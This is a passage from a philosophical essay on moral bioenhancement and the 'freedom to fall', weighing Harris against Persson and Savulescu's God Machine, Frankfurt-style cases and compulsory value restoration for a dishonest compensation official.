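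It isn't always clear, though, whether a treatment adds a motive or removes an obstacle. An official who feels little for strangers could be described as lacking sympathy or as biased towards people she knows. It may be more useful to ask what she thinks of the motive. James already regards his bias as alien to him. An official who has long wished she cared more about claimants might feel the same about her indifference, and welcome the drug. This is close to DeGrazia's account of authenticity, as Pugh describes it. On that account, a motive is a person's own if she identifies with it, and if that identification does not come mainly from influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. The second condition is needed because a strong enough drug could make her approve of whatever it made her want.

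Persson and Savulescu use a weaker argument when they discuss drugs that lower the sex drive of men who offend against children. They doubt that the drugs reduce these men's freedom, since the drugs weaken a desire to do something the men are not legally free to do. This misses Harris's point, because the freedom to fall is the freedom to do what is forbidden. Douglas's reasoning works better. A man who is horrified by his desires and fears he will act on them may well be freer without them.

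### When falling is a remote option

A person can become very unlikely to do wrong without medical help. Diéguez and Véliz describe someone whose upbringing and strong will have made serious wrongdoing a remote option. She could still choose it, but her principles and her aversion to evil keep her from doing so. They think these principles are the basis of her freedom rather than a limit on it, and they see no good reason to judge an enhanced person differently. They also point out that homicide rates in Europe have fallen over the last few centuries, as schooling, living standards and laws improved. It would be absurd to conclude that this decline has made Europeans less free.

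The historical example shows that people can become less likely to fall without becoming less free, but not that they would stay free if falling became impossible. Diéguez and Véliz say that an enhanced person would lose the freedom to fall "to a large extent" rather than entirely.

Diéguez and Véliz try to cover the stronger case with a story about a shop. Jane has one dollar and goes to a shop where everything costs a dollar. In one world the shop stocks 99 items, and in another it stocks the same 99 and a bag of rat poison. She has no rats, and she buys the same chocolate in both worlds. They find it absurd to say that she is less free in the world without the poison.

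Most readers will probably agree about Jane, but her situation is not much like the official's. Jane has no reason to want the poison, whereas the official has an obvious reason to lie, since it would please her superior. Harris thinks the official's honesty is a virtue partly because she could have lied. His example of the cancelled passport also suggests that people can be worse off without an option they would never have used. Harris can still accept that some options are worthless, as the shop example shows.

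Diéguez and Véliz also argue that an enhanced person may gain options. They imagine a woman whose rival is making her life impossible. Because of her fear and hatred, she thinks she can only leave the city or kill her rival. After enhancement she may be incapable of killing, but she realises that she could try to persuade her rival or make amends. Similarly, an official who is less afraid of her superior might notice that she could ask him for a larger budget or explain the rule about carpets to him.

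This makes the agent freer in the ordinary sense, and it is probably the best argument for enhancement from the agent's own point of view. But it does not fully answer Harris. All the new options are decent ones, and someone who could choose only among decent options, however many, would still lack the freedom to fall that he says virtue requires.

### Harris's appeal to the agent's own reasoning

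Harris's main answer is that legitimate methods work through the agent's own reasoning. *What Do We Have to Lose?*, an article about handing moral tasks over to technology, explains a consequence of this view. If a drug makes the official write an honest letter without such reasoning, she has not made a moral decision, even though the letter may do good. Harris even fears, in a passage quoted in *The composite redesign of humanity's nature*, that bioenhancement may dull consciousness until the person "is no longer choosing [actions] at all".

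One possible reply is that reasoning alone may not produce action. According to externalism about motivation, a person who believes she ought to mention the carpet will do so only if she also has a relevant desire. The drug would then supply the desire her reasoning needs to have any effect. She would still have to work out for herself what she ought to do.

Douglas challenges Harris with methods that involve no drugs. A philanderer keeps betraying his partners because of desires he wishes he did not have. He avoids places that arouse them, and tells his friends he will no longer go to a certain bar so that he will be embarrassed if they see him there. Another man, who feels too little sympathy for the global poor, sets his television to show disturbing images of poverty too briefly for him to notice, and his sympathy grows. Neither man has corrected a mistaken belief, and Douglas doubts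 that either has done anything impermissible.

As Pugh reports, Harris replies that both methods involve "cognitive mediation". The philanderer follows a conscious plan based on his understanding of cause and effect and his concern for others, and the man with the television has acted on reasons that remain available to him. But the same is true of James if he reads about the drug, thinks about the defendants in his court and decides to take it. And if somebody else secretly adjusted the television, the images would work just as well without any reasoning by the viewer. Harris's reply therefore seems to separate methods people choose for themselves from methods others impose on them, rather than drugs from other methods. He also approves of instilling habits of respect in children, which parents begin to do long before a child can assess their reasons.

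### The parity principle and the pink cells

Pugh connects Douglas's examples with the philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle. Under this principle, we should judge an intervention in the brain by its benefits and drawbacks, broadly understood, and not by what kind of intervention it is. If a drug and a change in someone's surroundings alter her motives in similar ways, we should treat them alike unless their benefits or drawbacks differ in some morally important respect. Harris implicitly accepts the principle, and it does not refute him, because he can count lost freedom as a drawback. But he then has to count it wherever it occurs, including in practices that nobody finds alarming.

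Pugh gives the example of pink paint in prison cells. In the late 1970s Alexander Schauss published studies suggesting that looking at a certain bright pink made people less aggressive. A naval correctional facility in Seattle painted holding cells this colour, now known as Baker-Miller pink, and reported fewer violent confrontations. The paint gave prisoners no reason to be peaceful, and they had not agreed to it. If an imposed drug takes away the freedom to fall because it calms people without persuading them, the paint should do so too. Yet few people would think that painting a cell pink undermines the basis of virtue.

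Later research has not confirmed that the paint works. *Are prisoners calmer when their cells are painted pink?* (Jarrett, 2014) describes a trial that Oliver Genschow led in Switzerland with 59 male prisoners who had broken prison rules. His team randomly assigned half of them to cells with pink walls, floors and ceilings, and the rest to white cells of the same size with grey floors. Trained guards rated each man's aggression on arrival and again after three days. Aggression fell, but no further in the pink cells than in the white ones, and this held both for men who had arrived more aggressive and for those who had arrived less so. The researchers speculated that pink cells might even do harm by humiliating the men inside.

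According to The Conversation's *Can pink really pacify?*, Schauss's own later work also found no effect. But the article also describes work by the psychologist Daniela Späth, who used a different pink in ten Swiss prisons. Over four years, guards reported less aggression among prisoners in the pink cells. These reports may not show that the colour had an effect, since prisoners in Genschow's white cells calmed down too.

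The paint's failure does not damage Pugh's argument, which concerns only what we would think if the paint worked. It does change what the parity principle implies about real prisons, because a treatment with no proven benefit and some risk of humiliation is hard to justify, whether it is paint or an injection. Douglas gives an example that does not depend on paint. Parents punish small children for hurting others and reward them for sharing, which arguably acts on the children's feelings more than on their reasoning.

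Critics of enhancement have looked for a difference that the parity principle would allow. Bublitz and the legal scholar Reinhard Merkel suggest that people have most control over influences they can perceive. A prisoner can see that the walls are pink, and may resent them or laugh at them, but she cannot see a drug working in her brain. The distinction is sensible, but it groups the hidden television images with the drug, because viewers cannot perceive those either.

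Another proposal, which Pugh takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, requires a dialogue in which each side can accept or reject what the other says. Cognitive behavioural therapy meets this standard because patient and therapist examine the patient's habits of thought together. Neither an imposed drug nor the paint meets it, so anyone who adopts the standard has to object to both. Pugh argues that the more valuable critics say the threatened freedom is, the harder this is to accept.

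For the official, then, how she came to take the treatment matters more than the fact that it is a drug. Bublitz imagines that someone spikes your drink with a substance that makes it slightly harder to concentrate. You remain responsible for what you do, but you can complain about the interference with your mind. The official could make the same complaint if her employer slipped a sympathy drug into her coffee, even if her letters improved. Diéguez and Véliz agree that secret or forced manipulation can limit autonomy. They think the threat is clearest in the first thing a person does afterwards, before she has had time to reflect on her new outlook. If the official learned about the drug and kept taking it after months of thinking about how it had changed her, it would be hard to say that her honesty was her employer's rather than her own.

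## Blocking the wrong decision

Persson and Savulescu think that a device for blocking the official's lies doesn't reduce her credit for being honest as long as the device never has to intervene. Their argument comes from a short paper on free will that isn't about enhancement.

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to do something. Black would rather not reveal his involvement, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide differently, he will make Jones decide as he wants, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. In later retellings, Black has put a chip in Jones's brain and wants him to shoot a man called Smith. Jones has his own reasons for wanting Smith dead. He decides to shoot him and does, so Black never has to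 act.

Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems as guilty as any other murderer. Frankfurt argues that this is because Black had no influence on what happened. Without Black, Jones would have had the same thoughts and fired the same shot. Frankfurt concludes that the principle of alternate possibilities is false and replaces it with a narrower one: people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. The narrower principle still excuses Kurt, since he stole the lunch only because someone had brainwashed him.

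Persson and Savulescu reverse the case so that the device favours good conduct. You weigh the reasons for and against an act and decide to do what is right. Unknown to you, a "freaky mechanism" in your brain would have made you decide rightly if you had begun to decide wrongly. The mechanism stayed idle, and you decided for the same reasons as someone who lacks it and clearly deserves praise. They argue that you deserve praise too, because praise depends on what actually led to your decision. They accept that you were not free to fall, but deny that praise requires that freedom.

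### The God Machine

The God Machine is a similar mechanism for the whole human race, but it acts only against grave wrongs. Savulescu and Persson introduced it in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), which Vagena translated into Greek in *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού* (2018). In the story, set in 2050, scientists can modify the neurons of human embryos so that each neuron emits a signal when it fires and can be controlled by light of the right frequency. A worldwide network collects these signals and passes them to a self-learning computer, which monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions and can change them within nanoseconds.

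The machine's designers wanted people to remain almost completely free, so it ignores minor lies and infidelities. People in the story disagree about whether it should prevent adultery and cheating in exams, but it prevents only acts that would send someone to prison, and the prisons close. In 2016 Persson and Savulescu seem to have the machine allow slightly more serious wrongs, since they include tax evasion, for which people sometimes go to prison. Neither version would stop the compensation official from leaving a carpet out of a letter.

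The 2012 paper and the 2016 article also differ on when the machine intervenes. In the 2012 paper, it acts once someone has formed the intention to murder and will inevitably carry it out. In the 2016 article, it acts as soon as someone is about to decide to murder, or immediately after the decision. In both, the would-be murderer notices nothing unusual. He feels a revulsion against killing, believes he has changed his mind and credits his moral education. People know the machine exists and suspect that it intervenes, but nobody knows how often.

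The machine rarely has to interfere, because in the story moral enhancement has by 2050 made people so altruistic and fair that hardly anyone chooses to do grave wrong. Savulescu and Persson propose the machine as a safeguard for cases where enhancement has not worked well enough. Some people in the story value complete freedom so highly that they take extra courses, including cognitive behavioural therapy, to rid themselves of all bad intentions. The machine then never has a reason to interfere with them.

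### Anna and Ben

Suppose two cousins, Anna and Ben, live under the God Machine and take turns nursing a rich uncle. Each will inherit half of his house. One evening Anna realises that a double dose of the uncle's heart medicine would kill him and that nobody would suspect her. She thinks of his trust in her and gives him the usual dose. The next evening Ben has the same idea and decides to go through with it, but the machine changes his mind. He feels a sudden disgust, puts the second dose back in the bottle and credits his mother for raising him well.

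The two sides largely agree about Ben. According to the 2012 paper, the machine subjects people like him to an alien will by replacing their immoral intentions with acceptable ones. Ben has lost his freedom to fall, and the machine has not made him a better person. Harris holds that being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong, so he would not give Ben any credit either. The two sides disagree about whether anyone should build such a machine, which depends on how much the freedom to fall is worth.

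Savulescu and Persson allow one case in which the machine might stop Ben without violating his autonomy. In that case, Ben has asked to be connected to it, knowing that he could be tempted. They compare this to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without following them to his death. Ulysses's order expressed his autonomy, even though he later begged the crew to untie him. Ben would deserve some credit for making such an arrangement, though still none for his change of mind at the bedside.

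Neither side says much about whether Ben is to blame. If the machine waited until he had decided to murder his uncle, he made that decision as fully as a man the police arrest on his way to commit a murder, and it would be odd to think better of Ben because a computer stopped him sooner.

The disagreement is about Anna. Persson and Savulescu think she acted freely and deserves as much praise as she would if the machine didn't exist. Harris thinks the machine threatens the responsibility even of people who never choose to do wrong.

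Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, raises a difficulty about praising Anna. Her evening and Ben's look the same to an observer, and Ben experienced his as a change of heart. So the family cannot tell which cousin resisted the temptation, and even Anna may wonder whether her decision was her own. Young argues that people under the machine seem unable to give warranted praise, to others or to themselves, for refraining from gross wrongs. This is mainly a problem about evidence, because Anna may deserve credit that nobody can justifiably give her. A record of the machine's interventions would remove the doubt.

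Young also makes the stronger claim that, in our world, refraining from gross wrongs deserves praise precisely because people are aware they could have done otherwise. Anna knows about the machine, so she knows she could not have killed her uncle. But it matters whether this knowledge affected her decision. If she gave the usual dose because trying anything else would have been pointless, she is like Kant's shopkeeper and deserves no moral praise. If she gave it because her uncle trusts her, it is hard to see why knowing about the machine should count against her.

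Young also doubts whether the machine is intelligible, given how philosophers usually relate intentions to beliefs and desires. Ben's case suggests why. He intends to give the double dose because he wants the house and believes the dose will get it for him. If the machine removes only the intention, the desire and the belief remain, and he may well form the same intention a minute later. The machine would have to keep stopping him or change what he wants. If it changed what he wants, it would be altering his motives, and the line between doing that and blocking decisions would be less clear than Persson and Savulescu suppose.

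### The locked room

Harris compares the freaky mechanism to John Locke's example of a locked room. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person the man has been longing to see, and locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays, without discovering that he could not have left.

Persson and Savulescu agree with Harris that this man is not free to leave. But they think he stays freely, because the lock does not affect his deliberation. He could be in the same state of mind as a man who correctly believes his door is open. If that man stays freely, they see no reason to deny that Locke's man does too.

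They add a version in which the man has no opinion about whether the door is locked. He could try the handle, but he doesn't bother because he wants to stay anyway. They think it would be peculiar if whether he stays freely depended on something he freely refrained from finding out. This is less convincing than their point about the man's deliberation, which does not need the extra story. If a man takes a coat from a restaurant peg without checking the label, whether he is taking someone else's coat depends on whose coat it is, which is exactly what he did not check.

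Harris replies with examples of losses that the victim never notices, such as the cancelled passport and the erased knowledge of Italian. In another, seriously ill people hoard painkillers to have a lethal dose if they need one, and the God Machine secretly replaces the painkillers with sugar pills. Some of these people die without ever having wanted to take a lethal dose. Harris thinks Persson and Savulescu would have to say that nobody had harmed these people or threatened their freedom. He takes them to believe that we have abilities only while exercising them, and lose them only when we try and fail.

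This is a misreading. Persson and Savulescu say that the freaky mechanism, though it never acts, deprives you of your freedom, and even your ability, to decide to do wrong. So they can accept that the patients lost something important when the machine took their painkillers. They can also say that the patients lost no credit as a result, just as the woman who stayed at home to nurse her father lost none because of her cancelled passport.

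Locke's example is consistent with both judgements, because the man in the locked room stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Harris quotes the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to show that, for Locke, voluntariness is not sufficient for freedom. That supports Harris's claim that Anna has lost a liberty, but it doesn't show that she deserves less credit, because voluntariness may still be sufficient for credit.

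We can praise Anna and still explain what an idle machine takes from her. Sparrow (2014), in *Better living through chemistry*, draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. Sparrow argues that people may be unfree even under a machine that would intervene only if they chose to act immorally. Similarly, a servant is in her master's power even if he has never interfered with her, but any kindness she shows the cook is still her own.

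### Ought implies can

Harris also claims that if responsibility does not require alternatives, we must give up the maxim that "ought implies can". A compatibilist would reject his first step, that the maxim rules out determinism. His second step, that the principle of alternate possibilities is true if determinism is false, is also doubtful. Determinism is false if even one event, such as the decay of an atom, has no sufficient cause, but that would not show that everyone who is responsible for an act could have done something else. For example, Locke's man cannot leave the locked room even if determinism is false.

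Persson and Savulescu answer more directly that, under the maxim, you must be able to do what you ought to do, but you need not be able to do the opposite. If you ought to stay in a room, you can do so even if the door is locked. Likewise, Anna can give her uncle the usual dose, as she ought to.

This answer works for Anna because she does the right thing. Frankfurt's Jones is a harder case because he does wrong. If he is to blame for shooting Smith, then presumably he ought not to have shot him. The maxim then implies that he could have refrained. But Black would have made sure that he shot Smith, so it seems either Jones is not to blame or the maxim is false. David Copp and other philosophers have used this kind of reasoning to defend the principle of alternate possibilities in cases of blame.

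One could therefore hold that blame requires an alternative but praise does not. The philosopher Susan Wolf defends a similar view on other grounds. She thinks people who do the right thing for the right reasons deserve praise even if they could not have done otherwise, but people who could not have helped doing wrong do not deserve blame. On her view, Frankfurt is wrong about Jones, but Persson and Savulescu are still right about Anna, and their reply to Harris about virtue needs only the claim about Anna.

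### Enhancement and guaranteed safety

By 2016, Persson and Savulescu had said plainly that the God Machine removes some freedom, though they think it removes only a little. Harris had compared living under the machine to selling yourself into slavery. They reply that it is more like accepting the laws of a decent state.

They say, in a 2012 passage that Specker and colleagues quote, that the law already denies us the freedom to commit serious crimes, and that the machine makes these crimes "strictly impossible". This has the same weakness as their argument about drugs for sex offenders, since a law against murder still leaves Ben able to murder his uncle. In 2016 they acknowledge that people can break laws but could not disobey the machine.

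Harris accuses Persson and Savulescu of saying "two mutually contradictory things". They say that we should motivate people to act morally without absolutely preventing them from acting immorally, but also that the world would be better with a God Machine, which does absolutely prevent some immoral acts. He points out that in 2008 they wanted moral enhancement to be compulsory and on a scale that would "ensure" that nobody used weapons of mass destruction. He believes they have retreated from controlling what people do to improving what people want, and that they now admit that the machine is not a moral enhancement.

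*Enharrisment* replies that the first statement is about moral enhancement, while the second is about a machine that might be justified even though it undermines freedom, because we have to balance freedom against other values such as well-being. The statements don't contradict each other. A doctor can recommend exercise partly because it leaves patients in charge of their own lives, and still think quarantine is justified in an epidemic even though it takes away some of that control.

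Harris is also wrong to treat the admission as new, because the 2012 paper already says that the machine is not in itself a moral enhancement.

But Harris has a point about what Persson and Savulescu's earlier argument required. In 2011 they still wrote of "the moral enhancement required to ensure" that nobody wipes out life on Earth. Moral enhancement as they later describe it cannot ensure this without something like the God Machine. So their claim that better motives leave freedom intact applies only to the part of their programme that cannot guarantee safety. To defend such a machine, they have to argue that preventing the harm is worth the loss of freedom.

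### Guidance control without alternatives

Frankfurt argues that responsibility does not require alternatives, but he leaves open what it does require. Fischer and Ravizza try to answer this by distinguishing guidance control from regulative control, which they illustrate with a car that has dual controls. Sally is taking a driving lesson and steers the car to the right because she wants to go right. Her instructor lets her, but he would have used his own controls to turn the car right if she had tried to go any other way. Sally has guidance control because she is the one steering, but she lacks regulative control because she could not have made the car go anywhere else.

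In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza explain when an agent's own way of deciding is moderately responsive to reasons. An agent deciding in that way must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. The agent must also be able to act on reasons, but the standard for this is lower. There need only be some possible situation in which the agent, deciding in the same way, would have a good reason to do something else and would do it for that reason.

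Anna meets these conditions. She would have given her uncle a double dose if the doctor had phoned to say he needed it, and she would have thrown the tablets away if the pharmacy had warned her that they were contaminated. So she has guidance control over giving the usual dose. Ben does not have guidance control over sparing his uncle, because the machine produced that decision and would have produced it whatever reasons he saw for killing him.

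In 2014, Harris described the freedom to fall as the freedom to decide for reasons, and guidance control also provides much of that freedom. Anna considered her uncle's trust and acted on it, lacking only the power to carry out a different decision.

This account excludes the God Machine from the process by which Anna decided. If we included it, the process would prevent the murder however she weighed the reasons, and would look much less responsive to them. Fischer and Ravizza leave out standby devices because they did not contribute to what the agent actually did, but they have no general rule for when two ways of reaching a decision count as the same. The lack of a rule seems harmless when a device is idle, since nobody would mention the instructor's unused controls in explaining why Sally turned right. If the instructor had been making small corrections throughout the lesson, it would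 be harder to tell how much of the steering was Sally's own.

### What other people think about Jones

Frankfurt's argument relies on readers agreeing that Jones is to blame, and Persson and Savulescu likewise appeal to intuitions about the freaky mechanism and the locked room. Philosophers might have unusual intuitions. Jason Miller and Adam Feltz investigated this in two survey studies, reported in *Frankfurt and the Folk* (2011). They gave people stories about agents who do wrong without the alternatives that philosophers have often thought necessary for responsibility. Respondents still tended to hold these agents responsible and to blame them.

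This makes it harder to defend the principle of alternate possibilities as common sense. It is weaker evidence about Anna, because the stories concern blame for wrongdoing rather than praise for doing right. On Wolf's view, blame is the harder case for Frankfurt, so people who blame Jones might be even more willing to praise Anna, but that would need a separate test. Some respondents may also have imagined that Jones could have decided otherwise, which is easy to do even after reading that he could not.

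### How does Black know?

Several philosophers, including Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet, argue that Frankfurt's story either leaves Jones an alternative or assumes something that Frankfurt's opponents reject. Black has to know in advance what Jones will decide, so he needs a sign. Suppose the sign is a blush, which Jones shows shortly before deciding to shoot someone. Black will step in if Jones does not blush. Jones blushes, Black does nothing, and Jones decides to shoot Smith. The objection is a dilemma about how the blush is connected to the decision.

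- If the blush, or whatever causes it, guarantees the decision, then something settled what Jones would decide before he decided it. People who think that determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that this Jones is to blame, and Frankfurt cannot simply assume that they are wrong.
- If the blush makes the decision likely without guaranteeing it, then Jones could still have decided not to shoot after blushing, and Black would have been too late. Jones may well be to blame, but he also had an alternative.

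Black could instead set the device to act if Jones has not decided to shoot by noon. Ginet argues that Jones still has an alternative in this kind of case. If he decides by himself at five to twelve, he could have refrained from deciding at that moment, even though he could not have put it off past noon.

Fischer supposes that the blush guarantees the decision. He then asks whether Black's presence could excuse Jones, leaving open at first whether Jones is to blame. It seems that it could not, since Black did nothing. So if Jones is not responsible, the reason must be how his decision came about, not his lack of alternatives. Opponents can reply that in this version the earlier causes had already removed Jones's alternatives. Black's presence then makes no difference, and we can learn little from its irrelevance about whether alternatives matter.

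In a version by two other defenders, Alfred Mele and David Robb (1998), a man is considering whether to steal a car. Black starts a process in the man's brain that will make him decide to steal it at a particular moment, unless he decides to do so by himself at that same moment. Nothing determines the man's own deliberation, and when the moment comes, he decides by himself to steal the car. Black does not need a sign of what the man will decide, because the process runs alongside the man's deliberation. Critics have questioned whether one process can block the other at the instant when both are due to produce a decision.

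Derk Pereboom's version keeps the sign but changes what it indicates. Joe is tempted to claim a tax deduction he is not entitled to. He can decide against it only if he first gives the moral reasons a certain amount of attention, which he can do whenever he likes. If he does, a device will make him decide to claim the deduction. He never gives them that much attention, and he decides to cheat without the device's help. Nothing guaranteed this decision, because Joe could have paid more attention, but the device would then have made him cheat. Pereboom thinks that Joe is to blame, and that his ability to pay more attention cannot be the reason. This version seems the most promising, because it does not assume determinism and still leaves Joe no way to avoid deciding to cheat.

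Harris cannot easily use the dilemma against Persson and Savulescu, because it depends on rejecting compatibilism, which he is inclined to accept.

However, the dilemma shows why it matters when the God Machine acts. If it acts just after a decision, it doesn't have to predict anything, but then Anna can still decide to kill her uncle and is only prevented from carrying the decision out. The 2012 paper accepts this in a footnote and points out that people under the machine are still free to *choose* to fall, which is the freedom Harris had said autonomy requires. If the machine works this way, Harris would have to base his objection on the loss of freedom of action.

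A machine that acts before the decision needs a sign of what the person will decide. Where nothing guarantees that decision, a sign that only makes murder likely will sometimes be wrong, and the machine will miss some murders. Its designers could avoid this by following Pereboom and using a stage that everyone goes through before deciding to kill, such as seriously weighing an inheritance against a life. A machine that always stepped in at that stage would never miss a murderer, but it would also stop people who would have gone on to refuse. Suppose Anna were deep in debt and spent an hour weighing her half of the house against her uncle's life. She might have been about to put the bottle away for his sake when the machine made her put it away. The machine would then have taken the decision from her just before she made it, even though she would have been better placed to earn credit than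 someone who was never tempted.

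## Reverting values after the agent has changed

Persson and Savulescu suggest that when the God Machine acts just after a decision, it might make the person "forget about the whole thing". Suppose it had done this to Ben. He decides to give his uncle the double dose, and a moment later the machine reverses the decision. Ben has chosen to fall, but he doesn't remain a would-be murderer long enough to hurt anyone.

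Restoration does something similar after a longer delay, and it changes more. The decision has time to become an act, and the act to become a habit, before restoration replaces the values behind the habit. The compensation official is therefore free to fall, but not to live by her worse values for as long as she likes. Harris does not separate these two freedoms, since he was attacking measures that would stop people before they did wrong. None of the writers discussed below had guaranteed restoration in mind either, so applying their arguments to the official extends them in ways the writers did not.

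### One fall, from start to finish

Suppose the official starts her job in January. In the spring her superior starts praising staff who keep payments low, and she stops mentioning carpets unless claimants ask. While she drifts, she has every freedom that Harris describes. She can mention the carpet in a letter or leave it out, nobody interferes with what she writes, and she has a reason for each omission, though a poor one. People often get worse without deciding to, and she has probably never decided to become less honest.

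In June a man with a flooded kitchen asks her whether the fund pays for carpets, and she falsely tells him it doesn't. Her choice determines whether he gets his money, so she passes even the test of making a difference that Pugh finds in Harris. If virtue requires the freedom to fall, she has as much of that freedom in June as anyone else.

In September the auditors find the letter, and the doctors give her an appointment for the following Monday. Over the weekend she can still write another false letter. She can also think about what kind of official she wants to be, but her choice has lost most of its effect. Whether she decides to stay as she is or feels ashamed and resolves to change, she will have her January values on Monday afternoon. If she has already recovered them by Sunday night, the doctors will find nothing to reverse. If she is still wavering on Monday morning, the treatment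 may deprive her of a change of heart she was about to have.

On Monday the doctors change her values without giving her any reason to change them. Harris's later complaint about bypassing reasoning applies most clearly here. On Tuesday, though, she weighs the next claim for herself and can lie about it if she wants to. She probably won't want to, just as she didn't want to in January.

The official's freedom of action depends on a delay before the auditors check her letters, and claimants can get hurt during that delay. Suppose she writes 20 letters a day. If the auditors check her work every 60 working days, she could send up to 1,200 false letters before anyone notices. If they check daily, she could send up to 20. If they read every letter before it leaves the building and call the doctors at once, no false letter reaches a claimant, but restoration then becomes a way of blocking what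 she does.

Even slow restoration completely prevents some wrongs, because they take even longer to commit. She can lie to one claimant in an afternoon, but she would need years to build a department in which nobody expects the truth, and she can never do that if the doctors always reach her within three months. Harris could fairly count this as a loss of the freedom to fall, so it is slightly too generous to say that restoration leaves that freedom untouched.

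### Choices that leave no mark

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares a man who has become unjust to someone who has thrown a stone and cannot get it back, though it was up to him whether to throw it. Likewise, the unjust man cannot become just merely by wishing to, but he is responsible for his character because he formed it by acting unjustly when he could have acted otherwise. Under guaranteed restoration, somebody always restores the agent's earlier values, so the official's lies have no lasting effect on her own values, even though they may have lasting effects on her claimants.

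This takes away one of her reasons for being careful. A decent person may refuse to tell a small lie partly because she is afraid of becoming a liar. The official has no such fear if she knows the doctors will repair her character. She still has the better reason, which is that someone would lose a carpet because of her lie.

Restoration can also undo the effects of her good choices. Suppose she spends five years learning how frightening an official form can be to someone who reads badly, and so becomes much more patient. In the sixth year she begins to lie. If the doctors return her to the values she had when she took the post, they remove her patience along with her dishonesty. If they instead return her to the values she held just before the decline, she can still improve her character by her own efforts but cannot make it permanently worse, which is a much smaller loss. However, the doctors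 would have to distinguish growth from drift, which may be difficult while both are happening. For example, an official who stops enforcing deadlines may be getting kinder, or she may have stopped caring.

### Learning from moral mistakes

Harris complains in *How to be good* that the God Machine would have prevented people from "learning from moral mistakes". Persson and Savulescu reply that he exaggerates, because the machine prevents only grave wrongs and people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion. They add that some acts have such horrific results that it is better to prevent them, whatever the wrongdoer might have learned. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes how a couple systematically abused their small daughter. People have told Ivan that man could not have known good and evil without such things, and he asks why man should know them "when it costs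 so much".

This is a good defence of a machine that ignores minor wrongs. It is less useful for an arrangement that reverses every drift, because the official's false letters are the sort of lesser wrong that Persson and Savulescu expect people to learn from. But restoration comes after the mistake, so the official may still learn from it if she remembers it.

Suppose she does. She rereads the June letter with her January values, is appalled, and tries to work out why she wrote it. She may realise that she is too eager for her superior's praise, and ask a colleague to check her letters whenever the budget is tight. She would then be wiser than she was in January. But if the treatment also removes her memory of those months, she goes back to work with no idea that she is capable of lying, and the same pressure will probably have the same effect. The man with the flooded kitchen will have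 been harmed without anyone learning from it. Ivan thinks that moral knowledge can require too much suffering, but it is surely worse to let people suffer for that knowledge and then throw it away. This is a particular difficulty for the insurer's engineers, because the notes that record their system's mistakes also made it drift.

Other lessons take so long to learn that any competent auditor would restore the person's old values first. A liar may need years to discover that her friends no longer confide in her. Harris wants people to be free to test their values by seeing whether holding them does any good, and restoration would cut this test short. Persson and Savulescu could answer that claimants should not be harmed so that the official can learn. That seems right where her lies cost people money they need, but less obviously so for vices that mainly hurt the person who has them.

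### Repentance and repair

Someone who repents without medical help usually sees that she has done wrong, regrets it, and changes because of that regret. The official changes first. On Monday the doctors restore her honest values, which make her regret the June letter. She can then apologise to the man and make sure he gets his money. If she remembers the lie, it seems she can repent of it and repair some of the damage, but she did not turn herself from dishonesty to honesty.

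In *Moral Blindness*, Harris asks whether anything that denied people the possibility of "autonomously choosing to try to be good" could properly count as moral enhancement. The official could make that choice in January and again on Tuesday. She could also make it in June, but doesn't. The treatment takes away her chance to make it later, as a dishonest person who has had enough of being dishonest.

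The philosopher Zachary Hoskins has a related worry about punishment. He thinks that offenders, as moral persons, can always reform, and that punishment disrespects them if it undermines their prospects of doing so. It could do this by weakening their ability or their motivation to reflect morally. Holmen (2021), in *Respect, Punishment and Mandatory Neurointerventions*, replies that compulsory treatment of the brain might strengthen both. Holmen cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 15 countries, in which about 26% of adult prisoners had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, ten times the rate in the general population. A prisoner who cannot concentrate may find it hard to think for long about what he did, and treating the disorder could help him.

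This is a good reply for treatments that help people reflect, but restoration gives them the conclusion without the reflection. If the doctors gave the official something to help her concentrate and left her alone with the June letter, she might reform herself, or she might read it carefully and decide that she had been right to save the fund money. An arrangement that guarantees her return to honesty rules out the second outcome.

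### Lewis on compulsory cures

In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), C. S. Lewis argues that curing wrongdoers could be crueller than punishing them. He attacks the view that crime is more or less an illness and that the state should heal criminals instead of giving them what they deserve. The cure would be as compulsory as the punishment it replaced. Lewis thinks a sentence can be just or unjust only because someone deserves it or doesn't, and that we can judge a cure only by whether it works. So if we stop asking what criminals deserve, he concludes, we no longer treat them as people with a claim to justice.

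Lewis also worries about who decides when the treatment ends. Anyone can protest that ten years is too long a sentence for stealing a coat, but only experts can say whether a thief is cured, and they may hold him until they are satisfied. Lewis also thinks that curing people against their will of something they may not regard as a disease classes them with "infants, imbeciles, and domestic animals".

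Some evidence supports the worry about time. Babbage's *C. S. Lewis and the Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* cites Jessica Mitford's account of California prisons, which introduced group therapy and similar programmes in the early 1950s. Over the next two decades, the median time prisoners served before their first release rose from 20 to 36 months, though other changes may have contributed. A Quaker working party reported in 1971 that convicts saw treatment as a humiliating game whose rules they had to learn to satisfy the parole board. Lewis had predicted that some patients would grow wise enough to cheat their captors "with apparent success".

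The official's treatment takes an afternoon, so she does not lose years of her life to it. But Lewis's defence of deserved punishment still bears on her case, because a fixed punishment leaves people free to stay fallen, while guaranteed restoration does not. A thief sentenced to two years is released at the end of them even if he still admires thieves and despises his victims, and the state has no right to keep him for that.

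In a later reply that Babbage quotes, Lewis said he would be glad if all punishments were also cures, provided the offender first deserved to lose his liberty. This leaves some room for restoration. An inquiry could find the official guilty of lying and then send her to the doctors, and it could do so again after each new offence. But it would still have to explain why a lie about a carpet deserves a new set of values rather than, say, a fine.

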